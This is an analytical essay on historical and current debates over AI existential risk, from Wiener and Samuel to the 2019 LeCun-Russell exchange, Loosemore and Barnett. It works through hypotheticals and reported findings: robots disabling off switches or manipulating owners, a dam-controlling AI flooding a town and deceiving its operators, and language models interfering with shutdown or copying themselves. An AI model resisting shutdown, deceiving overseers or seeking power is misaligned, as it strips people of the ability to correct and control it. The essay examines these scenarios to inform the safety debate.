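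A dog, however, doesn't know what its breeder is looking for. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI system that does know and hides its selfishness to pass. They object that the system would have to be selfish already, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, whose argument is about the origin of selfishness. It is less useful against the fear that a system might hide some other unintended goal, which could have come from a flaw in training. Boudry and Friederich say they don't rule out catastrophes of that kind, but they set them aside because natural selection wouldn't be the cause.

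Boudry and Friederich also deny that market competition must make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety and regulators insist on it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. They admit that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well, but they don't see why either difference would favour selfish systems.

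They concede that an army could breed AI for lethality, so "domesticated" doesn't mean safe. They also concede that AI systems could become a grave danger if they began to copy themselves and compete without human supervision. Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, although not as a result of evolution. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so on this point the two sides differ mainly about how close the danger is.

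### Where the objection succeeds and what it leaves out

The objection works well against stories in which a machine spontaneously comes to hate its makers, and such stories also appear outside films. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk in *AI going rogue?* and found that humanlike conceptions of AI were common. One of the papers claimed that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its "own mortality". Bareis and colleagues define anthropomorphism broadly enough to include comparisons between human and machine performance, so their finding doesn't mean that most of these papers predict a rebellion.

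The objection is also right that nobody can infer a machine's motives from its intelligence. But the best-known arguments for AI risk don't depend on that inference. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals, is very close to Pinker's point. This idea implies both Pinker's conclusion, that a brilliant machine needn't want to conquer anyone, and Bostrom's, that it needn't be kind.

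The objection doesn't address the possibility that the makers choose the wrong goal. LeCun and Zador write, as reassurance, that AI "can serve whatever goals we set for it". The control system in Wiener's bottle factory served the goal its owner set. It hadn't evolved or been copied from a brain, and it was neither faulty nor hostile. Everything the objection says about designed machines was true of it, and the owner still went bankrupt. LeCun and Zador's conclusion that even in the worst case the robots will stay under our command and "we will have only ourselves to blame" also describes the owner's situation.

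The point about faulty machines doesn't help here either. In the example of the 50-step takeover, a system with a wrong goal but no fault still has a 61% chance of success. Most wrong goals would give a system no reason to attempt a takeover, but that depends on what the goal is, which the argument from evolution doesn't address.

Goal misgeneralisation is a further problem for this objection. The CoinRun system that ran past the coin had no urge to dominate, but it also didn't have the goal its makers tried to give it. A designed machine may therefore not have "only the goals its makers give it", even if they chose its objective well.

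None of this shows that Pinker misunderstood the debate. He treats the wrong-goal problem as a separate worry and answers that an intelligent system would understand what people meant. LeCun and Zador's article doesn't discuss the wrong-goal problem.

### Whether instrumental goals smuggle the drives back in

People concerned about AI risk argue that a machine would want power because power and survival help with other goals. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), says that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will "derive this goal" of surviving even if nobody gives it that goal.

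Boudry and Friederich place this argument outside the scope of their paper, but Boudry takes it up elsewhere. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he says that natural selection is a proven source of selfishness, whereas the instrumental argument relies on "contested assumptions" about how thinking and motivation are connected. In *What Does AI Want?* he complains that most takeover scenarios "smuggle in" agents with drives like ours by using the word "goal" ambiguously, treating a programmed goal as if it were an evolved creature's. He says an evolved creature's goals stay with it in every situation and come with a deep impulse to survive, while a programmed goal is narrow, depends on the context and involves no such impulse.

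The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a related objection in the Quanta article, that someone asked to get a cup of coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure nobody can stop them. This is a fair point against the more extreme predictions. Hinton's claim is more modest, and the example is consistent with it, because a person fetching coffee still protects themselves by looking before they cross the road.

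The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further, arguing that a system can care about its survival only if it is organised like a living body, which has to keep maintaining itself or fall apart. Survival would then be its most basic concern and couldn't arise as a means to making coffee. He may well be right about caring, but the calculation that leads Omohundro's chess robot to disable its off switch doesn't depend on whether the robot cares about anything.

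Boudry's best example is a killer drone, which he describes in an exchange with readers of Human Progress. When ordered to find its target and blow itself up, the drone does so, with no instinct for self-preservation to stop it. A reader replied that the drone still has to survive until it reaches the target. Boudry answered that it wouldn't resist being switched off on the way if its operators changed their minds, because engineers can make a machine's goals conditional, so that it pursues the target while it is running and accepts interruption.

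In the earlier example, the robot could expect 990 wins if it disabled its switch and 800 if it accepted the 20% chance of being switched off. Now suppose its goal is conditional, so that games stop counting once the owner tries to switch it off. If the robot disables the switch, it can expect only 0.8 × 990 = 792 wins that count, so it does better to leave the switch alone and expect 800. Boudry is right that a goal of this kind removes the incentive to disable the switch, and that no law of intelligence restores it.

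But suppose the robot could also talk its owner out of using the switch, and that this took as long as disabling it. The owner would then never try to switch the robot off, all the games would count, and the robot could expect 990 wins. The new objective removes the robot's reason to disable the switch but still gives it a reason to manipulate the owner. Its designers could add another condition to prevent that, but only if they thought of it. In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, Boudry attributes conditional goals to "properly designed" AI systems. People concerned about AI risk could accept that claim and still worry that companies won't design their systems properly.

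Readers also confronted Boudry with experiments in which language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism so they could finish a task. He called this role-play, since the same models complied when the researchers worded the instructions differently. One reader pointed out that a model can lack a stable drive to survive and still not be completely indifferent to being shut down. Boudry granted this, and he agreed that an AI without humanlike motives could do terrible things. But he maintains that taking over the world against human resistance would require long-term planning and stable goals, which a system wouldn't get automatically by becoming more intelligent. He accepts that people could build a system with these traits on purpose.

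Estep agrees with Boudry that current language models have no fixed final goal, and says they contain goals "as a river contains water". But Estep thinks companies' actions could still gradually pass control to AI, without any machine having sought it. Companies already protect their AI systems from interference, improve them and acquire ever more computing power and energy for them, which is much of what Omohundro and Bostrom expected the systems to do for themselves.

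## Exchanges in which the two sides missed each other, 1960 to 2019

The claim that a machine has only the goals its makers give it was already causing misunderstanding in 1960. In May, *Science* printed Wiener's article with the bottle factory example. In September, it printed a reply from Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had written a program that learned to beat him at checkers. Wiener had used the program as evidence.

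### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

Wiener began by attacking what he took to be the ordinary person's view, that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. He thought this view reassured people that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. He pointed out that Samuel's program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, using tactics nobody had foreseen. Machines also work so fast that people may not understand what one is doing until it has finished and it is too late to object.

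He also expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be gone before the machine had enough examples, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice the nation.

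With invented numbers, suppose the machine's country has 20 cities, and the rules award 2 points for each enemy base the machine destroys and deduct 1 point for each city its country loses. A cautious plan destroys 10 bases and loses no cities, which scores 20. An all-out plan destroys 30 bases and loses every city, which scores 60 − 20 = 40, so the machine picks the all-out plan.

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of Samuel's answer. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that has not gone in, "barring of course, an infrequent case of malfunctioning". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones it derives from these by following the programmer's rules.

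All of this is true of the war-game machine. It has no will, and someone put in the 2 points and the 1 point. Samuel considered machines that do what their programmers specified and machines that malfunction, and evidently only the second kind worried him. Wiener's machine is of the first kind. In the phrase "as specified in advance", Samuel treats what programmers intend and what they write down as the same thing, but Wiener was warning about cases where they differ.

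Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions are also close to what Bostrom would later call instrumental goals, which don't require a will either.

But Wiener had given Samuel good reason to talk about wills and genies. He compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves who, he supposed, must often have dominated their Roman masters. He also wrote that as machines improved, the "dominance of the machine" foretold by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler was coming nearer. Even his fairy tales illustrated two different dangers. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory, because their wish left something out. Wiener put it next to the tale from the *Arabian Nights* of a fisherman who frees a genie that has vowed to kill him, where the danger is the genie's own intent rather than a wish taken too literally.

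Wiener's emphasis on originality also added to the misunderstanding. The bottle factory ruins its owner without any originality, by doing exactly what its program calls for. By arguing that machines could surprise their makers, Wiener invited a debate about whether they could, a question on which Samuel had strong views.

Samuel kept to his position in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), calling AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for Fortune, Burck (1964) reported Samuel's argument that people will necessarily stay on top because they must understand more about how to do a task before they can make a machine more capable of it. Samuel admitted one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought that anyone building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having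 a heart attack on the same night. Samuel was ruling out the danger of a machine acting independently, but the war-game machine doesn't need to act independently to be dangerous.

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener granted that in one sense the designer builds in everything a checkers program does. But he argued that if Samuel had foreseen all his program's habits, he should have beaten it easily, but for a while he lost to it fairly consistently. Wiener also restated the moral of the fairy tales, that magic gives you "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for".

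Wiener's clearest answer to Samuel's remark about malfunctions is probably in the same book, although he doesn't present it as one. Engineers were then enthusiastic about "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. A pump, for instance, should break down by emptying itself of water rather than by exploding. Wiener thought such devices were useful against a danger that people already understood but nearly useless against one they hadn't recognised. An army could fit them to every part of the war-game machine, and the machine would still choose the all-out plan.

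But Wiener also compared a programmer playing against his own program, in the same book, to God contending with the Devil, whom God created. Readers looking for a story about rebellion could find one there.

Long after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) returned to the subject in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, where he praised a paper Wiener had written in 1952 as level-headed. He contrasted it with Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and said that those fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. He quoted, with approval or at least without complaint, Wiener's statement that the danger from machines was not "an independent will" but "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. Wiener had meant this as reassurance, but it also fairly describes the bottle factory.

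### Two replies to Bostrom, 2016 and 2017

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the press was paying too much attention to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, so he surveyed experts. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the main American association of AI researchers sent 193 of its fellows a single question in March 2016, asking when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence" as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never.

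Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as over the horizon, which included 74 of the 80 responses. The subtitle of his MIT Technology Review article included the words "few believe AI is a threat to humanity".

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had asked researchers when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Russell had taken part in the survey and was one of the 54, so by Etzioni's reasoning he didn't believe in a danger he had been warning about for years. They added that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon, and that Bostrom expected it later than the researchers in his own surveys did.

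They cited a different survey, in which Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the effects of human-level AI. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that these would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is better evidence than a question about dates, but it still doesn't show how many expected a catastrophe, because someone who feared mass unemployment could have given the same answer.

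Near the end, Dafoe and Russell explained that the risk comes from putting into use "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", with results that may be unpredictable and impossible to reverse. Contrary to what the media had suggested, the machine needn't spontaneously become conscious and malevolent. They credited this concern to Wiener's 1960 article and said that nobody had solved the problem yet.

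In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting a fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. His only comment on their remaining differences was that "time will tell". He didn't discuss optimisation or objectives, so he left the central argument unanswered.

Etzioni made a different mistake from Samuel's. He answered a question about what could go wrong by saying that nothing would for a long time, but he didn't assume that Bostrom feared a breakdown or a revolt. Inverse, an online magazine, reported him as saying that it was reasonable to think about the danger over 50 or 100 years. The timing matters a good deal to anyone deciding how to spend money this year. Etzioni could have accepted everything Dafoe and Russell wrote about objectives and still thought the problem could wait.

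Etzioni's survey question mentioned neither malice nor slavery, but reporters added both. Inverse described the danger Etzioni was conceding as "malevolent A.I.". BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, a short summary of the survey, asked whether readers would live long enough to be "enslaved" and joked in a caption about Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

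Shermer (2017), in *Apocalypse A.I.*, described the wrong-goal argument correctly but then replied to something else. He retold Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI designed to make paperclips. It runs out of raw material, starts using whatever atoms it can reach, including those in people, and eventually fills the universe with paperclips. The AI doesn't malfunction in this story, and it has no grudge against anyone.

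Shermer gave four reasons for doubt. The first two were that such scenarios need a long series of things to happen, any one of which might not, and that AI was developing slowly enough for people to add checks and an off switch. Both apply to the paperclip machine, whether or not they are convincing. For the other two, he quoted Pinker's remark that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and he argued that a computer can't "want" to turn the world into paperclips unless it has emotions. Neither applies to the story he had just told. The machine does not aim to depose anyone, and saying that it "wants" paperclips means only that it chooses whichever action leads to the most of them.

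One reader, who didn't accept Bostrom's argument either, commented that Shermer had avoided it and might not have read the book. This was a little harsh, since two of Shermer's four reasons were relevant, but they would have applied equally to a machine that hated people. Shermer didn't ask whether anyone would build a machine with the goal Bostrom described, or whether a more sensible goal could go wrong in the same way.

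### The coffee robot, 2019

LeCun and Zador's *Don't Fear the Terminator* led to a much better debate when LeCun posted a link to it on Facebook and several well-known researchers joined in the comments. At the start of the transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019), a reader, Elliot Olds, complains that LeCun has never addressed the argument that power and survival are useful for almost any goal.

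Russell supported him with an example based on a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of an agent choosing actions to earn rewards. In the example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and a button would switch off the human. Russell said the robot would necessarily press the button, without any hatred, emotion or survival instinct.

The reasoning is the same as for Omohundro's chess robot. If p is the probability that the human switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee, the robot succeeds with probability 1 − p by leaving the human alone and with certainty by pressing the button. Pressing the button is therefore better whenever p is above zero.

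Bengio asked LeCun what he thought. LeCun said he understood the argument perfectly well but considered it relevant only in a fantasy world, where people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and stupid enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He gave five replies:

1. The robot has no more reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can then turn it off.
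2. Nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without including safeguards.
3. Its makers could add new terms to the objective when they noticed bad behaviour.
4. Even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack.
5. A second machine built only to stop the first would always beat it, given similar computing power.

Zador added that attacking people is risky for the robot, because they might retaliate.

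LeCun and Zador were both denying that the robot could press the button without penalty or risk. Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 1, a safeguard deducts c from the robot's score for pressing the button, and the probability that someone stops the robot in retaliation is r. Pressing is then worth 1 − r − c, and leaving the human alone is still worth 1 − p. The robot presses the button only if p is greater than r + c. If the chance of being switched off is 5%, for instance, a 10% chance of retaliation is enough to keep the robot from pressing it, even without a safeguard.

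Russell's conclusion was correct for his robot because he had set r and c to zero, while Zador's objection was correct for a robot in a world with other people. When Zador asked who had said that switching off the human was the best solution, Russell replied that this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador also soon changed the example from a robot that disables one person to one "killing all humans", which he argued would rarely be the best plan.

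In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, later complained that confusion hung "thick in the air" on both sides. Turner thought the two sides should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, given a realistic environment and the objectives a system might plausibly have. In the robot example, they needed to discuss how often p would exceed r + c, but they spent much of their time on whether it ever could.

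### When the misunderstanding ran the other way

By this stage LeCun had stopped relying on the argument that machines lack instincts, and his replies were about objectives, safeguards and defences. Russell nevertheless told him and Zador that the behaviour he feared had nothing to do with building emotions into machines, so arguing that there was no need to build them in was "completely missing the point".

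LeCun answered that simple terms in the objective could easily prevent dangerous behaviour, and that anyone arguing that survival emotions would inevitably lead to danger was, in turn, "completely missing the point". Russell had not made that argument and had said twice that emotions weren't needed. Both men had moved on from emotions, but each accused the other of still arguing about them.

In the thread, LeCun complained about an earlier *Vanity Fair* interview in which Russell had called LeCun's view of self-preservation "simply and mathematically false" and said that people had explained the matter to him "in very simple terms". LeCun took this to mean that Russell thought he was stupid. LeCun already knew the argument about wrong objectives, and his answer was that building a robot without safeguards would be like building a car without brakes. But Russell had just seen him publish an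 article that didn't mention wrong objectives, so it was natural for Russell to suppose that LeCun hadn't heard the argument.

The same mistake is easy to make with Pinker. Someone who knew only the line about alpha males that Shermer quoted might not realise that Pinker also has a reply to the wrong-goal fear.

### What the 2019 debate was really about

The participants made progress once the insults died down. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, asked why anyone would build a machine that didn't share our values. Richard Mallah replied that there are too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Russell said people were already building such machines, citing social media systems that select whatever gets the most clicks.

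LeCun, who worked at Facebook, replied that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He saw this as ordinary engineering: someone notices a bad side effect and changes the objective. Russell thought it proved his case, because a very powerful company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. They agreed on what had happened, and it supports both of them, since the objective was wrong and Facebook did change it.

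LeCun and Russell each left one of the other's points without a full answer. LeCun asserted that threats to humanity's existence "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change, which he blamed on corporations built to maximise profit, and LeCun didn't respond to the example. Russell gave little argument against LeCun's proposal for defensive machines, calling it terrifying and joking that the National Rifle Association would approve. Bengio guessed that Russell meant the defenders would have weapons and might be misaligned too. LeCun said he had in mind something more like a police force, with authority over AI systems but not over people.

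Bengio also suggested that the two sides disagreed because LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. If failure meant the deaths of 8 billion people, a 0.1% chance of it would mean an expected toll of 8 million. Two people could therefore agree on the probability and still disagree about how much to worry.

LeCun eventually listed points he thought they could agree on: nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to revision; people must revise them when bad effects appear; and training should provide an easy way to do so. He thought the real dispute was about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. Bengio replied that as systems become more capable, they can more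 easily exploit a flawed objective, the damage grows, and people have less time to react.

LeCun's list came only after a long and bad-tempered conversation. Nothing on it is about whether machines have instincts, and it describes what divides the two sides more accurately than anything in the article that started the thread.

### Words and images that set off the wrong reply

Newspapers were casting machines as villains in Wiener's lifetime. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a clipping about him with the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". Burck's article for Fortune began with Frankenstein's monster. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) said that LeCun and Russell were debating whether AI would "rise up and murder us all".

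Journalists weren't the only ones who wrote this way, as the following examples show.

| Words | Who used them | What they were describing |
|---|---|---|
| "dominance of the machine" | Wiener | Machines becoming more capable |
| "enslaved" | BioEdge | Bostrom's predictions |
| "malevolent A.I." | Inverse | The long-term danger that Etzioni conceded |
| "turned evil" | LeCun, in the 2019 debate | Badly designed machines |
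| "gone rogue" | Bengio, in the 2019 debate | Machines whose values don't match ours |
| "killer robots" | Zador, in the 2019 debate | AI takeover scenarios in general |

LeCun's phrase is the most surprising, because he called the machine evil while explaining how to deal with one whose objective was wrong. Bengio's "rogue" is harmless in context, because he immediately attributed the behavior to a "lack of value alignment". People were arguing over the same word again in 2026.

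"Self-preservation" causes subtler confusion because it can mean either an instinct or a means to an end. Russell meant a means to an end when he told *Vanity Fair* that a machine would have self-preservation even if nobody programmed it in. LeCun spoke of a "self-preservation instinct" but added that it would disappear once the robot had delivered the coffee, which an instinct would not do. He had understood Russell's mechanism but described it in the terms of the view he was trying to refute.

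Films make the two senses even harder to separate. LeCun and Zador's article in Scientific American mentions HAL, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which attacks its crew to preserve itself. An audience watching the coffee robot attack a man reaching for its off switch would see much the same scene, because a camera can't show why each machine attacks. So a listener who hears about the robot may picture HAL, decide that real computers have no fear of death, and dismiss the argument.

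Proponents of AI risk could have chosen a less dramatic example than that one. Wiener's bottle factory makes the same basic point about objectives without killing anybody, although it leaves out the off switch, which Russell wanted to explain. Proponents have also used images that suggest a breakdown. To show that discussing a technology's dangers doesn't mean ignoring its benefits, Dafoe and Russell compared AI to a nuclear power station that might melt down, and they went on to mention Chernobyl. The comparison works for that purpose, but a reader who takes it as a picture of the danger will naturally reply that engineers should build more reliable reactors. Greater reliability would make a reactor safer, but it would only have helped Wiener's factory make more bottles, because it wouldn't have corrected the factory's objective.

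## The objection that a competent system would not misread its instructions

Some critics, including Pinker, answer the wrong-goal fear directly. Pinker traces it to Wiener's stories about genies and the monkey's paw, and describes it fairly. An AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town, and one told to make people happy might put everyone on a dopamine drip. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they assume that humans are clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume that the AI is brilliant enough to rewire brains but "so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

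The objection's claim about the AI depends on what intelligence is. Pinker says that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is intelligence itself, not an extra feature that engineers might forget to install. He says the same of working out what a speaker means in context. On this view, a machine that floods a town because someone asked for a steady water level has failed at the reasoning that was supposed to make it formidable.

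If Pinker is right, a catastrophe caused by a wrong goal is a failure of capability, and a more intelligent machine would be less likely to cause one. Wiener's example of the bottle factory suggested that a more intelligent machine would be more likely to cause one.

### Loosemore's argument

Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College, developed the objection much further in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The paper starts from a scenario published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about AI risk. A superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness might find it easiest to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore says most of us would question the sanity of a person who suggested this, yet MIRI calls the machine superintelligent.

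He also takes up a dispute that began in 2006. Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, had imagined a neural network that learns to recognise smiling faces, and a superintelligence whose goal is to produce whatever the network recognises. The superintelligence might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Bill Hibbard replied that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky answered that even a million training pictures might not teach the network to exclude tiny smileys if none of the pictures contained one.

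Loosemore asks why the AI couldn't have "checking code" that compares its goal with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had thought this was an extremely good idea, but he warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore finds this odd because an AI that is supposed to check with the programmers before it acts should ask them before rewiring their brains.

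Loosemore's main charge is that the scenarios contain a contradiction. They assume an AI that treats its own conclusions as beyond question, which he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". But a superintelligence, he argues, would know that its concepts are fuzzy, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short. He imagines the programmers reminding the nanny of all this and telling it that the dopamine plan, which conflicts with their intentions, is a perfect example of an error. The catastrophe happens only if it replies "I don't care". He thinks no coherent system, let alone a superintelligent one, could know that it makes mistakes and act as if it didn't.

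He predicts that a badly designed AI would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. The version of the paper on the forum LessWrong, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, says only that the result would be "(probably) safer".

### Knowing what people meant and acting on it

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, gave the standard reply in the title of an essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Barnett (2023) quotes its central passage in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Bensinger argues that programmers have to write an AI's goal while they still understand human values imperfectly, and that the AI keeps acting on that imperfect understanding long after it is smart enough to understand human values fully. The programmers could tell it to adopt better values once it is smart enough, but they would have to code that instruction too, and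 the early system couldn't work out what they meant.

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam during a storm, and its objective is to keep the water as close as possible to a target level. It can also predict how the dam's operators would afterwards rate each action on a scale from 0 to 100. In the table, both scores deduct a point for every centimetre the water is away from the target, and the second also adds the predicted rating.

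| Action | Distance from target | Predicted rating | Score on level alone | Score on level and rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gates fully and flood the town | 0 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the gates partway and spare the town | 20 cm | 95 | −20 | 75 |
| Flood the town and persuade the operators that the storm did it | 2 cm | 90 | −2 | 88 |

If the system chooses based only on the level, it floods the town. It correctly predicts that the operators will give it a rating of 0, so it hasn't misunderstood them, but the rating plays no part in its choice. More accurate predictions wouldn't change that choice. This is all that "doesn't care" has to mean here, although the phrase can easily suggest a sulky or callous machine.

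Adding the rating to the score makes the system use what it knows about people. But the highest-scoring action is then to flood the town and deceive the operators, which is a milder version of Yudkowsky's rewired programmers. Loosemore's answer is to require the system to describe its plan truthfully and get consent before it acts. The operators will then refuse both floods, and the system will open the gates partway. This check prevents the disaster as long as somebody builds it and the system's description is honest and complete.

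His charge of contradiction is less successful. A system that doubts its own reasoning has cause to check whether opening the gates will bring the water to the target level. It will, so the system finds no mistake. The operators don't want a flood, but this would conflict with the system's conclusion only if its goal were to do what they meant. In that case, the designers would already have solved the problem.

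MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, makes the same point about people. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but people who learn this don't decide that contraceptives are abhorrent. As the agenda acknowledges, natural selection isn't a person, so nobody is disobeying it. The comparison shows only that an intelligent creature can know where its motives came from without changing them.

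This reply is a specific case of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A system can be good at reading intentions without having the goal of fulfilling them. Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something also applies to the system controlling the dam, because understanding what the operators want isn't the same as wanting it. He can consistently say that reading intentions is part of intelligence and that goals are not, but then we can infer from a machine's intelligence only that it will know what people meant.

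The orthogonality thesis doesn't establish how likely a bad goal is. In AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein distinguish a minimal reading from a strong one. On the minimal reading, being capable doesn't make a system good, so developers should work on both. On the strong reading, an AI's final goal is like a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. The minimal reading is enough to answer Pinker, who says the scenarios refute themselves. Showing that a catastrophe is likely requires something closer to the strong reading, but developers don't choose goals at random.

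### Two senses of "competent"

Much of this dispute comes from an ambiguity in words such as "competent" and "intelligent". A system can be competent at achieving whatever goal it has, or at doing a job the way the people who assigned it intended. We rarely need to separate the two when we talk about employees, because most employees want to keep their jobs. For example, we would call someone a bad builder for following an obviously mistaken drawing exactly, even if the brickwork was neat.

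People, too, can understand what someone wants and still act against it. A successful con artist has to know what the victim wants and believes, and uses that knowledge to take the victim's money.

Pinker and Loosemore use "superintelligent" to mean competent at the job, so they say such a machine wouldn't flood a town or drug its owners. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use it to mean extremely good at reaching its own goal. Both uses are ordinary, but only skill at reaching goals makes the machine hard to stop. Pinker assumes, without showing it, that a machine with that skill would also do its job properly.

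The same ambiguity affects whether the catastrophe is a malfunction. Loosemore's programmers tell the nanny that its conflict with their intentions is a reasoning error caused by a flaw in its design. They are right if the design calls for the nanny to follow those intentions, and in that case it is malfunctioning. But if the design calls only for maximum happiness, the nanny meets both the program standard and the objective standard, and its makers made the mistake. In a passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky uses "technical failure" for code that does not do what its author thinks, "though it faithfully executes as you programmed it". This wording adds to the confusion, because a reader could reasonably take a technical failure to be a breakdown.

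### Whether anyone would build the literal-minded machine

Loosemore's better argument is about engineering. In his view, people believe in the maverick nanny because they imagine a logic-based AI with a separate goal module, where one badly written line can ruin everything. He contrasts this with "swarm relaxation" systems, in which many simple elements settle on the answer that best fits many loose constraints. The same machinery would handle goals and thoughts, so everything the system knew about happiness would influence how it tried to make people happy. Loosemore notes that nobody has built a logic-based AI with human-level general ability, while about seven billion people are examples of the other type.

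Suppose the dam's AI judged each plan by a majority vote among 101 considerations, each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, the chance that most of them were wrong at once would be less than one in a billion billion, compared with 10% for a system with a single consideration. This is a powerful reason to prefer Loosemore's design, but the figure depends on the errors being independent. If all 101 considerations came from the same training data, and that data never included a flood, most of them could be wrong together.

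People are also less reassuring examples than he suggests. Salib and Goldstein point out in AI Frontiers that humans are human-like and fairly well aligned with one another, yet still pose a catastrophic risk to humanity. When people do terrible things to each other, it is seldom because they misunderstood what their victims wanted.

Pinker's account of how minds work also creates a problem for his objection. He describes intelligence as a "contraption of gadgets", each with its own knowledge and purpose, and uses this to argue that no AI will be good at everything. That counts against an all-powerful machine. But if the gadgets are separate, a system could be brilliant at chemistry and hopeless at understanding people, the combination he calls self-refuting.

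### How language models changed the dispute

Proponents of AI risk sometimes say that they never worried about machines failing to understand people. Their stories often gave a different impression. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) invented an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time until the outcome its user has described occurs. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the device throws her out of the building. The device also has a Regret Button and avoids any future in which the user presses it. When the user reaches for the button, a flaming beam falls and crushes them.

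In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI discussed the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares said that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic".

Unlike that broom, a modern large language model asked to fill a cauldron would normally stop when the cauldron was full. Barnett argued that this should change people's minds. He divided the problem into specifying what people value in a form that a machine can use, and getting the machine to act on it. MIRI had said both were hard. But GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, in words anyone could read. It also generally did what its users meant. Barnett concluded that specifying human values had turned out to be easier than MIRI expected.

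Barnett wrote his post to clear up a misunderstanding, and in it he warned readers that he was not accusing MIRI of thinking that AI would fail to understand human values. Yudkowsky replied in the comments as though he had. He said he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He said the hard part was getting something into its preferences, and that the complexity of human values made this harder. Barnett answered that he had never said otherwise. He later admitted that his careless wording had predictably led people to misread him, and one reader judged that the discussion had "essentially failed to make progress".

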